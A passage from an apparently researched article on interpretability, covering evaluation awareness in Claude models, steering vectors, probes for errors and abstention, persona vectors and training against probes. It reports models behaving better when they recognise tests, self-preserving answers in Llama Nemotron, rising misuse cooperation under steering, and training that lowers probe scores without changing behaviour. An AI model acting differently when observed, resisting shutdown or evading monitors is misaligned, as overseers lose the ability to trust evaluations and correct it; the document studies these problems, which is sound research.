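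Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Evaluation awareness has remained a concern since then. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of it. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic judges that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

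### Which behaviour is the real one?

Hua and colleagues could check their steered model against its known behaviour in deployment. Anthropic can't do the same for rare and serious misconduct, because it doesn't know what the model would do in a real case. If misconduct rises from 0 to 8 per cent when researchers suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, the real rate isn't necessarily 8 per cent.

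The result could mean that the model behaves well partly because it notices the test. Anthropic points out that this need not be strategic, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. But the push could also have removed suspicion that protects the model in real use. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" might make it easier for a fraudster to deceive the model. Or the push may have weakened careful reasoning or ethical concern in general.

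The card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses the first two readings. It suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also consider this under realistic conditions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this suggestion in *Claude Opus 4.6* and remarks that it should not be very difficult to test.

One way to test it would be to apply the same push to a large sample of real conversations. The explanations predict different results there:

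| What the push removes | Misconduct in tests | Misconduct in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recognition of a test | Rises | Stays the same |
| Suspicion that also protects against real misuse | Rises | Rises |
| Careful reasoning or ethical concern | Rises | Rises |

If the push also made behaviour worse in real conversations, the steered test results would probably overstate how badly the unsteered model behaves in deployment. If it didn't change behaviour there, the test results would be much more credible. A drop in ordinary reasoning ability would favour the last explanation over the one about suspicion. The main difficulty is that real conversations rarely offer an opportunity for serious misconduct, and any conversations a developer invents to provide one would also be tests.

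It is also unclear what the vector changes, because behaviour alone can't identify the internal change that produced it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, with features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. Steering that changes how well a model recognises tests may therefore also change its sycophancy, and vice versa. Anthropic thinks its own vectors are unlikely to contain ethical content by accident, since neither the sentence pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule this out.

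### Recognition without words

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, to look for unspoken recognition that it was being tested. In simulated conversations whose set-up did not mention testing, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed some sign of recognition, and in most of these the model had not written anything about a test.

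In one conversation, a bank customer hinted at suicidal thoughts while asking about beneficiaries. The model treated the customer as possibly in distress and gently offered crisis resources, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "AI safety test scenario". Similar descriptions appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic. The method therefore seems to produce few false positives, though coding sessions contain few high-stakes situations that could be mistaken for tests. The verbalizer might also be describing how artificial the text looks, whether or not the model acts on that. A mean-difference probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

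Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but, in at least some measurements, had less effect on whether it recognized them without saying so. A model's rarely mentioning tests is therefore poor evidence that it believes the situation is real.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) gives more direct evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour without the model putting it into words. The paper studied a model trained to behave differently in tests, and split the usual steering direction into a part for recognising the test and a part for choosing the action. Steering along a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, but its mentions of testing did not rise in proportion. Other experiments suggest that once the model does write that it is in a test, the statement reinforces the change in behaviour.

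The paper also tried nine kinds of steering vector on Kimi K2.5, the open model with the most evaluation awareness in its survey. Four copied methods from the Claude cards. Of those four, only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios worked on Kimi, and it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harmful behaviour at every strength, even when it lowered awareness. An evaluator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the vector. The paper suggests that the new vector mainly represents talking about tests.

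A model's behavior also depends on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (ICML 2026) examined Qwen3 32B's written reasoning about potentially dangerous requests. Sometimes the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes it thought the user was testing its limits. Without steering, it complied 32.1 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions.

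Steering changed how often test-aware answers suspected a test of limits rather than a test of ability. One setting cut the share that mentioned a test of limits from 43.9 to 19.4 per cent, and the gap in compliance between the two kinds of answer grew to 45.5 points. Steering in the opposite direction left a gap of 23.6 points. If about 24 in every 100 test-aware answers switched from suspecting a test of limits to suspecting a test of ability, and the gap stayed at its original size, compliance across all test-aware answers would rise by about 8 percentage points with no change in total evaluation awareness. A single measure of how much steering suppressed awareness therefore doesn't show whether the test became more realistic.

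### Steering towards the thought of a test

A developer might also induce test recognition during real use, so that the model always behaves as it does in a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on both suppressing and inducing recognition. Suppressing it in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, with a method based on that of Hua and colleagues, left the rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged. Inducing it cut that rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent and raised the share of answers containing words about testing from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent.

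The null result from suppression is only weak evidence that the model was not already behaving better for the test, because it hardly ever mentioned being tested even without suppression. Inducing recognition did change its behaviour, but nearly 40 per cent of its answers were still self-preserving, and the method would require the model to treat every real situation as possibly artificial. That could be dangerous in a clinic, where a model that mistakes a message about swollen lips for an exercise may give the answer it predicts an examiner would want, which may not be the right advice for the patient.

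## What can a readout do when steering fails?

A readout can still prevent harm when steering fails, because people and programs outside the model can act on it. A program can withhold an answer that a probe marks as doubtful, ask the model again, or steer only in the doubtful cases. Developers can also use the readout during training to reduce the model's errors. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually lost correct answers, extra computation or a readout that becomes less trustworthy.

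### Withholding doubtful answers

Liu's 29 steering settings did not reliably improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical exam questions, but a probe could still pick out some of the errors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu fitted a probe at layer 21 to tell right answers from wrong ones once the model had finished writing. On 1,273 test questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.610, which is low but better than five simple uncertainty measures, the best of which reached 0.569.

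Withholding the 40 per cent of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy on the rest from 66.8 to 72.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 questions, Llama would then give 434 right answers and 166 wrong ones, instead of 668 and 332. This halves the number of wrong answers but loses 234 right ones. Withholding 400 answers at random would remove about 133 wrong ones, so the probe accounts for only 33 more. A clinic might still accept this if a doctor answered the 400 withheld questions, but it would have to pay for the doctor's time.

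The probe had done better on held-out answers from the training questions, with an AUROC of 0.716. Liu attributes most of the drop to sampling, because the training answers were sampled much more randomly than the test answers. If so, training the probe on answers sampled the same way as those it will judge in use should recover some of the loss. Asking Llama to state its confidence as a percentage gave a similar AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The probe's main advantage is probably that it doesn't change the answer.

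### Steering towards "I don't know"

Steering can also make a model abstain. This is easier than steering it to a right answer, because the same response works for every question. When Che and Li repeated a published intervention of this kind, the number of questions the model declined rose from 132 to 316 out of 400. It is harder to make a model decline only the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

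Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and allowed their three models to say "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones. If none of the six was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the wrong answer, and confident when at least four did. They then steered each model towards "unknown". The vector was the mean difference between questions with no right answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose by:

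| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers | Uncertain errors, random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In Gemma, the push turned about 59 of 328 uncertain errors and 12 of 576 confident ones into abstentions, and lost 5 of 644 right answers. That is a very good tradeoff, but it leaves over 560 confident errors in place. These are arguably the most dangerous, since a user who asks again will usually get the same wrong answer.

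Steering rarely produced the right answer, even when the model had given it in at least one of the five samples. It corrected 3 to 11 per cent of these errors, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for a random push. These percentages are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions. Sadeghi and Becker think the push switched the model between nearly tied answers rather than helping it retrieve a fact.

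### Asking again

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer makes its usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is correct. This often fixes unlucky errors on questions the model usually gets right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. The majority of nine independent answers will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 10 per cent of the time.

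On Liu's test set, a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to 72.7 per cent. The vote was bound to fix every "overthinking" error, because Liu used that label only for questions the model gets right at least six times in ten. It fixed 18.6 per cent of the other errors. At least one of the ten answers was right for 94.2 per cent of the questions, but ten random guesses among five options would include the right one 89 per cent of the time. The 94.2 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that a better way of choosing among the answers would raise accuracy much further.

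Voting doesn't use a readout. When Liu instead used the correctness probe to choose the best of ten answers, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, slightly less than with voting. With only three answers, the probe reached 70.6 per cent and voting 69.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe therefore adds little here for choosing between answers, but it might be more useful for deciding which questions need more answers. Generating nine extra answers only for the 40 per cent of questions with the lowest probe scores would reduce the average from ten answers per question to 4.6.

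A second attempt can make answers worse. When Liu told Llama to criticise and revise its own answers, Llama corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct ones wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as option letters, so it is much harder to use with differently worded replies to a patient.

### Steering only when the probe fires

In the tool-call method of Wang and colleagues, a probe determined whether to push and in which direction. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to set the strength as well. At each layer, a linear probe estimates the model's error, defined as one minus the probability of the correct label. The method adds nothing unless the estimate exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. It then adds the smallest push that brings the estimate down to $\alpha$, using the same formula as Buurmeijer and colleagues.

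Hedström and colleagues choose $\alpha$ from ten candidates by testing each one on separate labelled questions. They accept a candidate only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates, $N$ the number of questions and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a false result. For a risk of 1 per cent, the required gain is 6.2 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 12.3 points with 250. If no candidate passes, the method leaves the model alone. Strictly, the margin should probably be twice as large, since steering can change the score on a question by −1, 0 or 1 and this form of the bound is for quantities between 0 and 1. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy on similar questions, so steering can still break individual right answers.

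They tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On spam detection, the method recovered up to 87 per cent of the missing accuracy, which is like raising accuracy from 60 to about 95 per cent. It helped much less on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Of 24 comparisons, 3 showed a gain, 19 no change and 2 a very small loss. The spam result may partly reflect a small model's bias towards one label, which the method can correct by applying the same push to every message.

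The earlier estimate of a gate's benefit, for 1,000 answers with 200 errors, rests on an assumption. If the gate flags 75 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the right answers, a push with the best rates of Basu and colleagues, 24 per cent fixed and 6 per cent broken, fixes 36 answers and breaks about 5. But this holds only if the gate and the push succeed independently, so that flagged errors are as easy to fix as any others. If $g$ is the chance that the gate flags an error and $f$ the chance that the push would fix it, the number fixed is really

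$$200 \times \big(\bar g\, \bar f + \text{Cov}(g, f)\big),$$

where the bars stand for averages over the errors. Suppose that half the errors are near misses, which the push fixes 44 per cent of the time, and half are firm errors, which it fixes 4 per cent of the time. The average is still 24 per cent. A gate that flags every firm error but only half of the near misses still catches 75 per cent of all errors, yet the push now fixes 26 instead of 36. A gate with the opposite preference would lead to 46.

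The same problem arises with right answers, as Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment roughly shows. They set their gate to flag about 10 per cent of the questions each model had answered correctly. If the push changed these answers no more often than other right answers, the gate should have cut the losses to about a tenth. It cut them only from 7 to 2 percentage points in Llama, from 3 to 0.8 points in Qwen, and from 5 answers to 4 in Gemma. So the false alarms seem to fall on right answers that are easy to change, presumably because the model is unsure of them. In the example, the push would break 48 right answers without a gate. A gate that cut this to three-tenths, as in Llama and Qwen, would leave 14 broken, compared with 5 if it cut the losses to a tenth.

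The gate still improved on a weaker push that was applied to every question and lost as many right answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, abstention on uncertain errors rose by 29 points with the gate and 25 with the weaker push in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. They had required in advance that the gate keep at least 80 per cent of the original gain with at most half the losses, and it met this standard only in Qwen. A simpler gate, based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens of the answer, met it only in Llama.

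A gate can also fail because its probe is applied at the wrong moment. Liu tried gated steering on 300 medical questions, with a probe fitted on finished answers. While Llama was still writing, the probe predicted an error at 93 per cent of the tokens, so the gate was almost always open. This version fixed 37 answers and broke 46. The best variant adjusted the strength of the push to the probe's score. It fixed 45 answers and broke 37, a gain that could easily be due to chance. *Dr. No* (2026) also uses a gradual gate, to steer models that answer questions about images towards abstention. The push gets stronger as the model's own abstention features become more active, which is meant to avoid making the model refuse indiscriminately.

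### Steering during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in research at Anthropic. A persona vector is a single direction that researchers can use to monitor a character trait or to steer a model during or after training. To find it, they instruct the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in some answers and to avoid it in others. They average the activations over each answer's tokens, then take the difference between the means of the two sets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the procedure can start from just a plain-language description of the trait.

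To monitor a trait, researchers measure how far a model's activations lie along the trait's vector, for example before and after further training. To suppress the trait in a finished model, they subtract the vector while the model runs. Preventative steering instead *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would teach it that trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, applies the vector at every token during training and removes it at deployment.

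The idea is that the weights don't need to learn what the vector already provides. Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy level of 2 and the training data reward a level of 10. Ordinary training would change the weights enough to raise the level by 8. If the vector supplies 6 of that increase, the weights supply only 2, and the model is at level 4 once the vector is removed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured how well this works and its side effects. They trained three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. The table gives the scores with the strongest preventative steering. Its last column gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the models complied with after hallucination training, without and with the vector.

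| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Most of the unwanted trait usually remained. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests, and the text stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only these would have seen no side effects. But the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect was welcome, perhaps because the vector mostly undid damage that the hallucination data had done to refusal. With the sycophancy vector, some results got worse. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, and the larger Qwen's compliance on another safety test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

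Subtracting the vector at run time kept trait scores below 6 per cent in all three models. But in Llama, strong steering against hallucination reduced the coherence score to 40 per cent. Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering only to the original models, which already had low trait scores, so their results can't show which of the two methods would better protect a model from the same bad data.

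### Probe scores as a training signal

A probe can also grade a model's answers during training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe fires, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
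3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues had fitted all the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the claims by searching the web.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely.

The full system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the corrections, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Using the readout to monitor the original model and insert corrections in the same way, without training on it, reduced false claims by about 31 per cent, roughly half of the full system's reduction.

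Grading the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The trained model made as many claims as before and scored about the same on most standard tests, with a drop of 2 points on MMLU. But the detector caught only 56 per cent of the false claims in the final system. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. The same Gemini set-up graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the training and the evaluation.

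*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) goes further and uses probes as the only signal for better behaviour. The training penalises each token's activation by

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z),$$

where $z$ is the probe's score for harmful or dishonest text. A second penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were. With a fixed probe, the first penalty fell to zero while the model continued to comply with harmful requests. When the experimenters refitted the probe after every update of the model, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate test, Qwen3 14B's honesty score under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

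Training can lower the penalty without improving the model's behaviour. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, but the harmful behaviour depends on their sum. Training could move an activation from (2, 0) to (−1, 3). The probe's score falls from 2 to −1 and the penalty falls to zero, but the sum is still 2, so the behaviour is the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Refitting the probe helps because it can then find the signal in its new position.

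Training against a lie detector may produce a model that lies as often as before and a detector that no longer catches the lies. For this reason, Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Two precautions worked reasonably well in these experiments. One is to keep refitting the probe. The other, which Prasad and colleagues used, is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's text. The new model then can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, and Prasad and colleagues accept that this might happen with more training.

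*Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports that newly fitted probes could still detect both properties after training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original values. This is encouraging, but the new probes needed labelled examples and were tested on examples of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that they would catch a new kind of lie that the model had learned during training. A probe can also penalise a bad answer without specifying what a good one would be. The models trained against harmfulness behaved better, but they almost never refused openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text.

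### Judging a readout by the decisions it improves

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that covers all these uses. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Steering a model counts, and so does deciding when to trust its answer, override it or pass the question to someone else. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support it. A suggestion that a probe "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

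Orgad and colleagues argue that the field would have more impact if it tracked what its findings allow people to do and compared the results with those of ordinary methods. Some researchers object that curiosity-driven work often proves useful in ways nobody could have predicted. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work has value, and they don't think every paper needs an immediate application.

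By this standard, Basu and colleagues' medical probe could be useful even if nobody can steer with it. It was 96 per cent accurate on 400 patient messages, so it made 16 mistakes. A nurse who read only the messages it flagged would read between 128 and 160 of them and miss at most 16 of the 144 hazards, whereas the model missed 79 by the original keyword count. A clinic would still need to test the probe on matched messages by the same writers and compare it with a classifier that uses only the text of the messages. If that classifier helped the nurse just as much, the clinic would have no reason to read the model's activations.
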